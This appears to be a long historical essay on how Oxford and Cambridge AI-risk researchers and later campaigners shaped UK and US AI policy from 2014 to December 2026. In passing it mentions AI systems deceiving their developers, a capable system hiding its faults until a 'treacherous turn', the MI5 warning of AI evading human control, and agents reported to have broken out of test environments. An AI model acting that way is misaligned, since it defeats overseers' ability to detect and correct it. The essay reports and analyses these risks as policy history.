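The peers thought existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors, with enough money and power to do it, and did not want a general AI law. They asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, to find out who would be liable if an AI system caused harm. They also wanted the government to bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with other countries'. Britain counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", so hardly any weapon would qualify.

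Their best-known proposal was an AI code with five principles:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use it to weaken people's privacy or rights over their data.
4. Everyone should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside AI.
5. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

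The first principle resembles what Bostrom and his institute had asked for, though the phrase "common good" is too widely used to trace to them. The last principle assumes that people decide which powers a machine has. Although it sounds as if it deals with AI risk, it therefore does not address Bostrom's concern that a capable system might learn to deceive its developers without permission.

The Cambridge visit had a clearer influence. The committee put the suggestion about unpublished research to Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, who preferred guidelines to fixed rules. The peers then chose a milder measure, recommending that universities and research councils fund AI research only if applicants showed how others might misuse it and what they would do to prevent this.

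The committee also reported the Leverhulme researchers' warning that countries in an arms race might neglect safety. It concluded that Britain should steer the world towards cooperation, and recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a framework for ethical AI. The peers also discussed Putin's remark about ruling the world and the large sums that China and the United States were spending, so the researchers were not the only influence.

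The organisations concerned with AI risk therefore had most success with dangers from people, such as crime and international rivalry. Peers could picture a hacker or a hostile government and knew what kind of official might stop one. They had no such picture of a machine pursuing the wrong goal, and the few people who might have described one mostly talked about other things. In this respect the committee's report is much closer to Felten's advice at the APPG meeting than to Bostrom's.

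### The government's reply

Ministers replied about ten weeks later. In their covering letter of 27 June, the science and digital industries ministers, Gyimah and James (2018), called the report "timely" and "well-informed". Computer Weekly's *Government welcomes Lords AI report, vaunts industrial strategy* (2018) described the reply as supportive, which was true of its tone.

*Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) opens with what AI could do for productivity, public services and the early diagnosis of disease. Ministers wanted a "more constructive narrative around AI" and expected three new bodies to build public trust: an Office for AI, an AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In 2016, MPs had asked for a single standing commission that would also advise on limits to AI's progress.

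Ministers were less accommodating on some points. The committee wanted industry to tell people when AI was making important decisions about them. The government promised to raise this with the AI Council but left the choice to individual businesses for the time being.

The committee and the government differed more seriously over AI systems that nobody can explain. The committee had called it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a full explanation of its decisions. This might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks, which often could not give one. The government agreed that transparency was important, but warned that too much emphasis on it could deter developers and that in deep learning it might be "prohibitively difficult". Ministers saw this difficulty as a reason to ask for less transparency.

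Clement-Jones praised the committee's "high degree of unanimity" when he opened the Lords debate on 19 November 2018, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). The peers had reached agreement more easily because they had set aside the most disputed question about AI.

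## Oxford's Governance of AI Program, 2015–2018

### From occasional witnesses to a research team

Before 2017, FHI's researchers usually reached officials through individual invitations. Bostrom and Cotton-Barratt gave evidence at Westminster, and Niel Bowerman, who had become FHI's assistant director, spoke at a European Parliament hearing on the law and ethics of robotics. According to FHI, he warned the legal affairs committee that some advances in AI could be destabilising and that some countries might adapt badly. The Global Priorities Project advised governments on all kinds of catastrophic risk, but FHI had no team dedicated to how governments should handle advanced AI.

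In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded $1.5 million, about £1 million, for a joint policy centre at FHI and CSER. This was the largest grant in a round with nearly 300 applicants, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Musk paid for most of the round, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, added $1,186,000. Smaller grants to Cotton-Barratt and the AI researcher Owain Evans brought the total for FHI's researchers to $1.8 million.

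In *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, Kumar (2016) described the plan for the new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. Its staff would focus explicitly on the long term and develop policies for governments and companies to enact. Bostrom cited nuclear fission as a warning, because policy had often come after the technology. He thought safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so people had to devise them before anyone could build one.

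By September 2016 the centre had written papers and held workshops, but it had not produced a policy that a government could enact. Toby Ord had drafted a study of the lessons of the atomic bomb project about secrecy and rivalry, and Bostrom had examined whether AI developers should publish their work openly. Carrick Flynn of FHI was helping Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, set up a research group on the global politics of AI.

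In 2017 Dafoe joined FHI and established the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which he directed with Bostrom. The reasoning, Sandberg explains, was that even if researchers solved the technical problem of AI safety, companies and governments would still have to use the solution and might have reasons not to.

### Who paid for it

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1,620,452, which helped fund Dafoe's programme. FHI's annual income was about £1 million, mostly from academic grants that arrived in large and unpredictable amounts. It planned to add £1 million of the new money to its £327,000 in reserves and spend the rest on junior staff. With larger reserves, FHI could offer someone a job before knowing whether a grant application had succeeded.

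Nick Beckstead, who assessed the request for Open Philanthropy, knew FHI well because he and Ord had written the 2014 chapter for the government's chief scientist. He praised *Superintelligence* as the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) also lists his reservations that much of FHI's most important work came from Bostrom, who gave junior researchers little guidance, and that FHI had "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy". A programme under a second senior academic partly addressed the first concern, though Dafoe's background was also in research.

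A much larger award followed in July 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years, slightly more than the £13.3 million in FHI's own accounts of the grant. Besides Dafoe's team, the award covered research on biological risks, work on humanity's long-term future, and a training programme for young researchers led by Cotton-Barratt. Some of the money depended on FHI finding people to hire.

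The award was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, according to Sandberg, but FHI never spent a large part of it. The faculty had too few administrators to process the appointments, and it later stopped FHI from hiring at all.

Musk had helped to start the work, but by 2018 it depended heavily on a single funder from the effective altruism movement, Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner, who worked for Open Philanthropy, co-wrote the programme's best-known report, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, advised Dafoe on his research agenda. When Open Philanthropy praised the programme, it was partly judging work that its own people had helped to shape.

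### Six early members

By the end of 2018 the programme had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, according to GovAI's annual report. Dafoe counted more generously when he told a podcast that almost a dozen people were working on governance (80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* has the interview). These six people were among the earliest members:

| Person | Training | Work | Known ties to the AI risk or effective altruist communities |
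|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Doctorate in political science, Berkeley | Director; previously assistant professor at Yale | FHI research associate; spoke at two effective altruism conferences in 2017 |
| Carrick Flynn | Law degree, Yale | Helped to set up the programme | Began at FHI as a volunteer |
| Jade Leung | Studying for a doctorate in international relations, Oxford | Researcher and project manager | Spoke at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco |
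| Ben Garfinkel | Degree in physics, mathematics and philosophy, Yale | Researcher on security | Took part in FHI's discussions of technical AI safety |
| Baobao Zhang | Studying for a doctorate in political science, Yale | Surveys of researchers and the public | None known from before the programme |
| Jeffrey Ding | Studying for a doctorate in international relations, Oxford | Researcher on China | None known from before the programme |

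Dafoe was the only one of the six with an established academic career. He had a post at Yale and was also at home among effective altruists, two of the sources of authority that had gained earlier speakers a hearing. His field was political science, whereas most of the professors who had advised MPs and peers on AI were computer scientists or engineers.

Flynn's degree could have led to a well-paid legal career or a government job. Bostrom recalled that Flynn instead volunteered at FHI, at first for "the lowest-level office tasks". That suggests strong commitment to the institute's cause, and FHI would probably not have found him through an ordinary academic job advertisement. Ding and Leung took a more conventional path, as graduate students at Oxford.

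Four of the six had studied or taught at Yale, so Dafoe's academic contacts probably mattered as well as FHI's. The team was still close to the effective altruism movement, which funded much of its work, and its members gave six talks at the movement's conferences in 2018.

None of the six was mainly a computer scientist. This was an advantage for questions about treaties, rivalry between states and public opinion, but it left the programme dependent on others to judge what AI systems could do. Dafoe drew on AI safety researchers such as Dario Amodei and Jan Leike for that knowledge.

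### Dafoe's research agenda

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out what the new field should study. Dafoe finished a first draft in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He distinguished AI safety, which concerns how people build AI, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions in which they build and use it. For example, it is a governance problem if a laboratory knows how to make a system safe but skips the work because a competitor is close behind.

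Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects to develop AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy within six to 24 months. Its staff don't know which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. They need to decide whom to tell and how to use what they build, and governments need to decide how to respond. Dafoe wanted researchers to prepare advice for that situation in advance.

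He divided the subject into three parts, which he compared to the planning of a new city:

- **The technical landscape.** Planners must know the price and strength of steel. Researchers on AI must estimate what systems will be able to do, how soon, and how much effort it will take to make them safe.
- **AI politics.** Developers, residents and businesses want different things from a city. Companies, governments and the public also have competing interests in AI, and may harm one another by pursuing them.
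- **Ideal governance.** Planners need a design that the parties could agree on. For AI this means the laws, norms and institutions that people would choose if they could cooperate.

One of Dafoe's technical questions is relevant to the White House's 2016 plan to watch for milestones. Suppose AI progress depends on three inputs, X, Y and Z, and is limited by the scarcest, so that progress equals min(X, Y, Z). If Y and Z are at 1 but X is at 0, progress is 0, and it jumps to 1 once researchers raise X to 1. An official who watched only what AI systems could do would see no progress until X rose. Governments would therefore also need to track inputs such as computing power and data.

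Dafoe listed four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Rulers could use surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons to make a dictatorship almost impossible to remove. AI could make nuclear war more likely by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first, or by speeding up a crisis until people can no longer manage it. Superhuman systems with the wrong values could cause human extinction. Finally, competition could force everyone to give up more and more of what they value to keep up.

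Only the danger from superhuman systems with the wrong values is clearly AI risk in Bostrom's sense. Dafoe connected it to politics by arguing that it becomes much greater if countries and companies race, since safety research takes time and money. Armstrong, Bostrom and their colleague Carl Shulman had modelled such a race and found that teams may put speed ahead of caution when the winner takes everything. Ord's early work for the strategic AI centre was more hopeful, suggesting that fully rational competitors might have strong incentives to avoid such a race. Neither result settles whether real governments understand the danger well enough to act as Ord's competitors would.

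Dafoe also chose a broader term than superintelligence, "transformative AI", by which he meant systems that could radically change people's welfare, wealth or power. Officials who doubted that superintelligence would ever arrive could still accept that AI might alter the balance of power between states. He admitted that the broader term "may take our eyes off the most important impacts".

To estimate timing, Dafoe used a survey that he, Zhang and Evans had conducted with Katja Grace and John Salvatier of the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent gave AI roughly a 10% chance of outperforming all humans at every task within a decade, and a 25% chance within two. The respondents were machine learning researchers, and so a less self-selected group than most of those in the poll the White House had cited. Dafoe still warned that they had no proven skill at forecasting.

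There is little evidence that governments used the agenda. Dafoe wrote it for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme risks, and named effective altruists as an example. The people he thanked include Yudkowsky, Soares, Muehlhauser, Tallinn, several political scientists and Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, so at least one commenter had held high office.

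Dafoe's document also contained few instructions for officials. He claimed that government leaders were asking for guidance, but the document consists largely of questions. In a part of Kumar's article that dates from 2018, Leung said, "We don't have sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". Bowerman's group had admitted much the same after its 2014 meetings in Whitehall.

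The team could reasonably defend its delay, because bad advice on a poorly understood subject could do harm, and rules are hard to remove once governments adopt them. But the best reply to the White House's 2016 argument for setting superintelligence aside would have been a specific policy that made sense only if the danger was real, and because of the delay, the programme still had none ready two years later.

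### The report on malicious use

The programme wrote more about criminals and hostile governments. In February 2017 FHI held a workshop in Oxford on the misuse of AI, with experts on AI safety, drones, computer security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), came out a year later. It covered only intentional harm from technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

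These limits excluded accidents, mass unemployment and a race in which developers sacrifice safety. They also excluded most of what worried Bostrom, but made it easier for people who disagreed about superintelligence to work together. The 26 authors came from FHI, CSER, OpenAI, a digital rights group, a Washington defence think tank and a computer security company, among others. They included Amodei; Greg Allen, who had co-written the Harvard study for Matheny; and Joanna Bryson, who had argued against an intelligence explosion at the parliamentary meeting in 2017.

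*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued chiefly that AI reduces the work needed to carry out an attack. A fraudster once had to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and studying a few victims to write each one a convincing message. If software can do the studying and writing, the fraudster can send convincing messages to many people. More people can then carry out such attacks, and they can target victims who were not previously worth the effort.

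Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to three areas:

- **Digital security.** Attackers could automate hacking, imitate a person's voice, or corrupt the data from which another AI system learns.
- **Physical security.** They could use swarms of small drones that no human team could steer, or cause self-driving cars to crash.
- **Political security.** Governments could analyse surveillance data on whole populations, and propagandists could forge videos or aim messages at particular people.

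"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) suggested that defenders would probably do well where a solution was visible and companies already had reasons to adopt it, as with spam filters. It was less optimistic about defending against manipulation, since people are harder to secure than computers. It left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

The report ends its main analysis with four recommendations:

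1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse.
2. AI researchers should consider how others might misuse their work, and warn the people affected when they can foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practice from computer security and other areas with longer experience of such problems.
4. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

The recommendations were general, but the proposals for further study were more specific. Researchers might assess the risks of some papers before publishing them, as biologists sometimes do. A company might let customers use a powerful system over the internet without giving them the software itself, which is how many companies now sell access to language models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that openness had helped the field advance, and warned companies not to use security as an excuse for commercial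 secrecy.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* returned to highly capable AI only in its conclusion, which imagined powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property. Anyone who stole or copied such a system could direct it at a new target. This danger is in one way the reverse of Bostrom's concern that a machine would pursue goals its makers did not intend, because the stolen system would do exactly what the thief wanted.

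More than 50 news outlets, including the BBC and the *New York Times*, covered the report, according to GovAI. Its influence on officials is harder to separate from that of earlier contacts. The House of Lords committee made its recommendation on the misuse of AI research two months after the report came out, but committee members had already heard part of the argument in Cambridge from Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the report.

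American officials had also considered the problem. Brundage and colleagues cite a congressional hearing, the White House's Pittsburgh workshop and a Department of Homeland Security report that had raised it. No ministry had commissioned their work, so nobody in government had to respond to it formally. Its clearest contribution was to combine scattered concerns into one framework that police, defence and technology officials could all use.

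### Jeffrey Ding on China

In March 2018 the programme published Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, which already worried policymakers in Washington. Ding compared the plan with earlier Chinese technology policies and examined how it would affect what AI progress depends on, such as hardware, data and talented scientists. He also built an index of national AI potential, on which China scored about half as high as the United States.

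The result was relevant to AI risk even though the report was mostly about industrial policy. If American officials overestimate China, they have a stronger reason to hurry and less patience with safety work. The index could not measure everything that matters, and the gap could close, but it gave readers who had heard only that China was about to overtake America a reason to be less alarmed. Ding, Toner and their colleague Remco Zwetsloot later warned in *Foreign Affairs* against treating AI as a contest that one country must win. The programme's researchers also wanted to know what Chinese experts thought about safety and cooperation, since any agreement between the two countries would depend on those views.

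GovAI reported that dozens of outlets cited Ding's work, including the *Washington Post* and Bloomberg, and that he was invited to lecture to Washington policy circles at Georgetown University. He also translated Chinese writing on AI in a weekly newsletter, which made him useful to readers who did not know Chinese. This is better evidence of access than the programme has for Dafoe's agenda. It does not show that Ding influenced policy, because Congress was already worried about China when it created its commission on AI that August.

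Ding succeeded for different reasons from Bostrom. He gave officials facts about China, a rival in which interest was already growing, and they could use those facts without first accepting an argument about superintelligence.

### Dafoe at the European Parliament

On 10 October 2018 Dafoe spoke at a public hearing of the European Parliament's Subcommittee on Security and Defence. Anna Fotyga, a former Polish foreign minister, chaired it. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Tim Sweijs at the European Parliament SEDE Public Hearing* gives the programme. The first panel discussed how AI would affect defence. Dafoe spoke on the second, about regulation, with Marcel Dickow of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs.

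Dafoe lists his talk in *Select Recorded Talks* as "Governing AI Security Risks". The organisers introduced him as director of the Governance of AI Program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where his team worked on the hearing's subject. EU countries control their own armed forces, so the subcommittee could discuss rules for military AI but not impose them. No European decision is known to have followed from his evidence.

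The European Parliament also published work from the programme. Its Scientific Foresight Unit, which advises members on new technology, included an essay by FHI's Miles Brundage in a collection of differing views called *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* Brundage made a case for "conditional optimism", arguing that AI could greatly benefit humanity if people handled the technical, ethical and political problems well.

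Dafoe also lists a talk to senior Canadian officials, evidence to the British all-party group on AI, a European Commission workshop and a meeting on autonomous weapons held alongside intergovernmental talks. He gives no dates for these, and some may have come after 2018. The Center for the Governance of AI's *About us*, written after the programme changed its name in 2018, describes it as actively advising governments and mentions events involving the German foreign ministry and the US Congress. An event "involving" Congress could be anything from a formal hearing to an informal meeting with aides, so the list shows that officials were willing to listen but not how much attention they paid.

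### What Oxford gave, and what it cost

Oxford's name made the team easier to invite. A subcommittee's staff could confirm Dafoe's position there in a minute, but would have needed days to assess the arguments in his agenda. The name probably helped Ding even more, because he was a graduate student writing about a subject on which many people in Washington claimed to be experts. The university also gave the team doctoral students, colleagues in other departments and a reason for foreign scholars to visit.

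Oxford's name was not a substitute for useful knowledge. Ding had information that officials wanted, and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described dangers that officials already had staff to handle. Dafoe's agenda also carried Oxford's name, but it gave officials less to act on, and there are fewer signs that they read it.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had to follow the rules of a philosophy faculty. In its early years, academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so FHI had to favour candidates whose work they would recognise. Someone like Flynn, who had a law degree and no significant academic publications, could join most easily as a volunteer. FHI welcomed the 2017 grant partly because unrestricted money would let it hire more flexibly than large academic grants did.

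FHI faced delays even when it had funding. According to Sandberg, it took 308 emails, read and written, to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. One of FHI's administrators invented a unit of work called "the Oxford" equal to that amount. Sandberg tells the story from the institute's side, and the faculty may have had good reasons to be careful about a group that grew to around 40 staff on short-term donations.

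In 2017 Dafoe had a small team that few officials had heard of, and Oxford's reputation was useful enough to justify a good deal of paperwork. As the programme grew and became known for its own work, it needed that reputation less, but every new appointment still had to go through the faculty. The programme left Oxford in 2021.

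## Where the early contacts led after 2018

### Matheny at Georgetown, the White House and RAND

Jason Matheny, the former FHI associate who had run IARPA, became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in January 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* puts the founding grant at $55 million over five years. This was about three times what the same funder had promised FHI six months earlier. Open Philanthropy later added $8 million. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, lists an August 2021 notice that the centre's funding had passed $100 million over five years.

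CSET's donors cared about humanity's long-term future, but the think tank mostly wrote about ordinary policy. For example, its staff sent the Department of Homeland Security a comment on how long foreign students may stay in the country, and Matheny testified before the House Budget Committee, according to CSET. Shahar Avin had told British parliamentarians in 2017 that governments could influence AI through the training and movement of skilled people. Officials could use CSET's research on that subject without having a view on superintelligence.

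Matheny then returned to government under President Biden. ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists three titles for him, including deputy director for national security at OSTP, the office that ran the 2016 White House inquiry. According to the U.S. Congress, he led White House policy on technology and national security. It is hard to know which decisions he changed, because officials rarely publish the advice they give.

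In July 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and he still held the post in May 2026 (RAND, 2026). Under him, RAND has made AGI part of its national security research, whereas in 2017 the JASON scientists had advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President* (2026) describes a division that includes a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence and an initiative on forecasting, which Matheny had promoted at IARPA.

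RAND also worked for the British government, which commissioned it to study what to do if people lose control of an AI system. According to the House of Lords Library's summary of the July 2025 report, RAND's researchers wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs. They also wanted developers to prepare ways of containing a system quickly, and governments to consider making companies report incidents. RAND's European branch wrote the report, and Matheny is not known to have worked on it.

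### Oxford and Cambridge researchers in Whitehall

The pandemic made people in Britain more willing to listen to those who studied catastrophes. FHI's researchers set up a forecasting project that supplied analysis to officials in several countries. Sandberg writes that Covid made global risks "far more salient to decision-makers", who already knew FHI from earlier work.

In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could withstand extreme risks of all kinds. Its eleven authors included Toby Ord of FHI, who was listed first, Haydn Belfield of CSER, and Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung of Oxford's governance programme. The government was preparing a resilience strategy at the time, and the Paymaster General, a minister in the Cabinet Office, mentioned the report favourably in a speech. The speech shows that the report reached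 a minister, but not that it changed the strategy.

In September 2021 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Toby Ord at the UN General Assembly. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) compares humanity to an adolescent, and Johnson borrowed the comparison to argue for action on climate change. The quotation shows that Ord's ideas had reached Downing Street, but it isn't evidence of interest in AI. Ord also advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk and future generations.

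Several of FHI's junior researchers went into government on secondment to advise on technology policy. Sandberg does not name them or their departments, so readers cannot trace their work from his account.

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The published list of participants included the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the governance programme, by then an independent centre. The attending countries signed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Attendance is evidence of access, but it does not show who supplied that phrase.

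At the summit, the government launched the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Leung, one of the earliest members of the Oxford programme, became its chief technology officer. She is the clearest example of someone from the small group of 2018 taking a post in a British government body responsible for AI risk.

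The institute's work also resembles what FHI had requested. In 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked MPs to support academic research on making machines act in line with human interests, or to have the government study the subject itself. The institute now does both, with its own teams working on control and alignment and a £15 million fund for outside researchers. No document connects this to his evidence, and anyone designing such an institute in 2023 might have chosen the same work.

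### Leaving Oxford

The governance programme had become FHI's largest team by the time it left Oxford in 2021 to escape restrictions from the philosophy faculty's administrators. It continued as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) stayed at Oxford, where, from 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring. Its lead researchers and many of the younger ones gradually left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit. Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

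The closure did less damage to FHI's influence on policy than it would have in 2016, when MPs relied on an Oxford research fellow to explain the subject. By 2024 former staff worked in government, companies and new non-profits. But the closure meant the loss of a university institute whose researchers could work on a question for years without a client.

### The complaint about shared funders

As these people gained influence, critics began to ask who was paying them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked with Jeffrey Ding in the Oxford programme. Critics argued that the network shifted Congress's attention from present harms such as bias to speculative ones. They also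 argued that licensing rules for powerful models would protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the same funder.

In a second article that December, Politico reported that staff at RAND, Matheny's organisation, had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. If the report is right, this is a rare case in which people from the early network helped to change what companies had to do. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

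Horizon replied that it was independent and did not tell its fellows which policies to support. RAND also defended its work as independent. These replies address direct instruction, but a funder probably has more influence through its choice of which researchers to support.

The public record supports the part of the complaint about a small network. Luke Muehlhauser, who assessed the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, had previously run MIRI and written a paper with Bostrom. He recommended funding a think tank whose leader was a former associate of another AI risk organisation. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, then named CSET as one of four organisations to support for the sake of the long-term future.

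It is harder to decide whether the influence was undue. Matheny had directed a federal research agency, so a president's staff might have wanted him regardless of who funded his think tank. Open Philanthropy published its grants, so officials could look up who had funded the advice they received. The charge that the network served AI companies also fits some of its members poorly, since people worried about superintelligence often want to stop those companies from building it. But Open Philanthropy had helped fund FHI, CSET and RAND, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it might seem.

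### The Lords in 2024 and 2026

Ten years of meetings had not persuaded Parliament. In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Existential risk took up seven of the report's 259 paragraphs, and the peers thought an existential catastrophe highly unlikely within a decade. Their view was closer to that of the 2018 Lords committee, which had called the real risks of AI "far more mundane", than to the Bletchley declaration their own government had signed.

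On 8 January 2026 peers debated a question from Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, about what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He cited the head of MI5, who had warned in October 2025 of AI systems that might evade human control. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Fairfax calls superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanks ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on it, for helping him prepare his speech. He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from building it in Britain, and seek an international ban.

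Several peers supported him, but others had different worries. Baroness Bennett, a Green, thought there was a lot of hype about AGI and spoke about power cuts. Baroness Kidron feared dependence on American companies. She argued that AI would escape control because people had built systems that nobody was responsible for, not because it "suddenly becomes clever". Her explanation is compatible with Bostrom's, since an unsupervised company is also less likely to notice that a system has the wrong goal.

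Baroness Harding, a Conservative, suggested a review like Mary Warnock's inquiry into fertility treatment. FHI and its partners had proposed the same thing to MPs in 2016. Three weeks later Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford professor of engineering, supported her idea and suggested that the Alan Turing Institute could help run it, as MPs had recommended in 2016. Neither peer mentioned the earlier proposals, and they may well have come to the idea independently.

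Tarassenko was speaking in a second debate, on 29 January, which Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had called to ask for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hunt compared the moratorium to the treaty against chemical weapons. Baroness Neville-Jones agreed that the danger was real but thought a moratorium impossible while Trump was president, and Tarassenko considered it unenforceable.

Lord Markham made the fullest case against Hunt's proposal, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He said North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they need huge factories that other countries can see. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a "one-sided moratorium" would help the worst regimes develop it first. Hunt wanted countries to stop together, so the objection to a one-sided moratorium did not apply to his proposal. Markham's point about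 hiding was stronger, though Lord Goldsmith had partly answered it in the first debate. Goldsmith argued that the most advanced AI depends on chips made with a small number of highly specialised machines, and that companies install those chips in enormous data centres, which governments could monitor. Avin had made a similar argument about hardware in 2017.

Lord Clement-Jones had changed his position more than any other peer. He had chaired the 2018 committee, which opposed a general AI law and set superintelligence aside. Now he told the House that he was "increasingly alarmed". He had signed an international call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. He also rejected the approach his committee had favoured, asking how a regulator could control the use of something more intelligent than itself.

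### From expert evidence to a campaign

Up to 2018, researchers mostly answered questions that politicians had chosen. Bostrom described the danger to peers in 2014 only because one of them asked, and in 2017 he did not mention extinction. ControlAI could brief individual members without a committee's invitation. It helped them with what they wanted to say, and they could then raise the subject themselves. At the second debate, Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it for its support.

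It also built a public list of more than 100 supporting parliamentarians from several parties and gave them a specific demand, whereas FHI's witnesses had usually asked for research.

The drawback of the campaign's method is that nobody questions the source. Baroness Ritchie relied on ControlAI's briefings when she told peers that no technical solution was in sight, whereas MPs in 2016 could question Cotton-Barratt about the same subject. Errors are also more likely to go unchallenged in a short debate. Lord Strasburger described misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed", but Bostrom's concern was that a machine's goals would be wrong from the start.

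In September 2026 the campaign produced a bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced to the Commons. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence and create powers to monitor and control work towards it. The legal news service Out-Law News noted that bills MPs introduce without government backing very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support this one but were considering narrower measures against risks to national security.

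### The British government in late 2026

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers had still not published a bill when peers debated the subject in January 2026. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said it would be very difficult for one AI law to cover everything and that regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers "a free pass". Leong said the government was still working out at what level to regulate.

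The government still held that position in the autumn. Goldsmith asked in September what ministers were discussing with other governments about the dangers of superintelligence. The government's answer of 28 September, published by UK Parliament, restated its policy on regulating the use of AI and described the AI Security Institute's work with its foreign counterparts, but did not mention superintelligence. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

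On 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*. Among the gaps it identified were the lack of a legal right to examine models, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to stop dangerous development. The committee pointed out that AI agents had recently broken out of test environments. In 2016, MPs had thought it too soon for sector-wide regulations.

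On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek as president of the G20 in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
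- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first describes AI risk in plain language. It is the hardest to achieve if a capable system can hide its faults, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but did not announce a law to enforce the four aims. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that ministers wanted international agreement before dedicated British legislation. As of 5 December 2026, the prime minister had spoken of losing control of AI as a present danger, but Britain still had no statute on the subject.

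### Why the cause is hard to prove

Burnham gave reasons for his speech other than Bostrom's 2014 evidence. He read out part of a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute. The Institute warned that companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that this is speeding up development, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham also mentioned a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had made possible.

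In mid-2026, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham did not treat AI as a priority in itself and was trying to fit it into plans for decentralisation and public services. Within months, his priorities had changed. New AI abilities and incidents can explain the timing, but the argument that machines might escape human control cannot, because it was already decades old.

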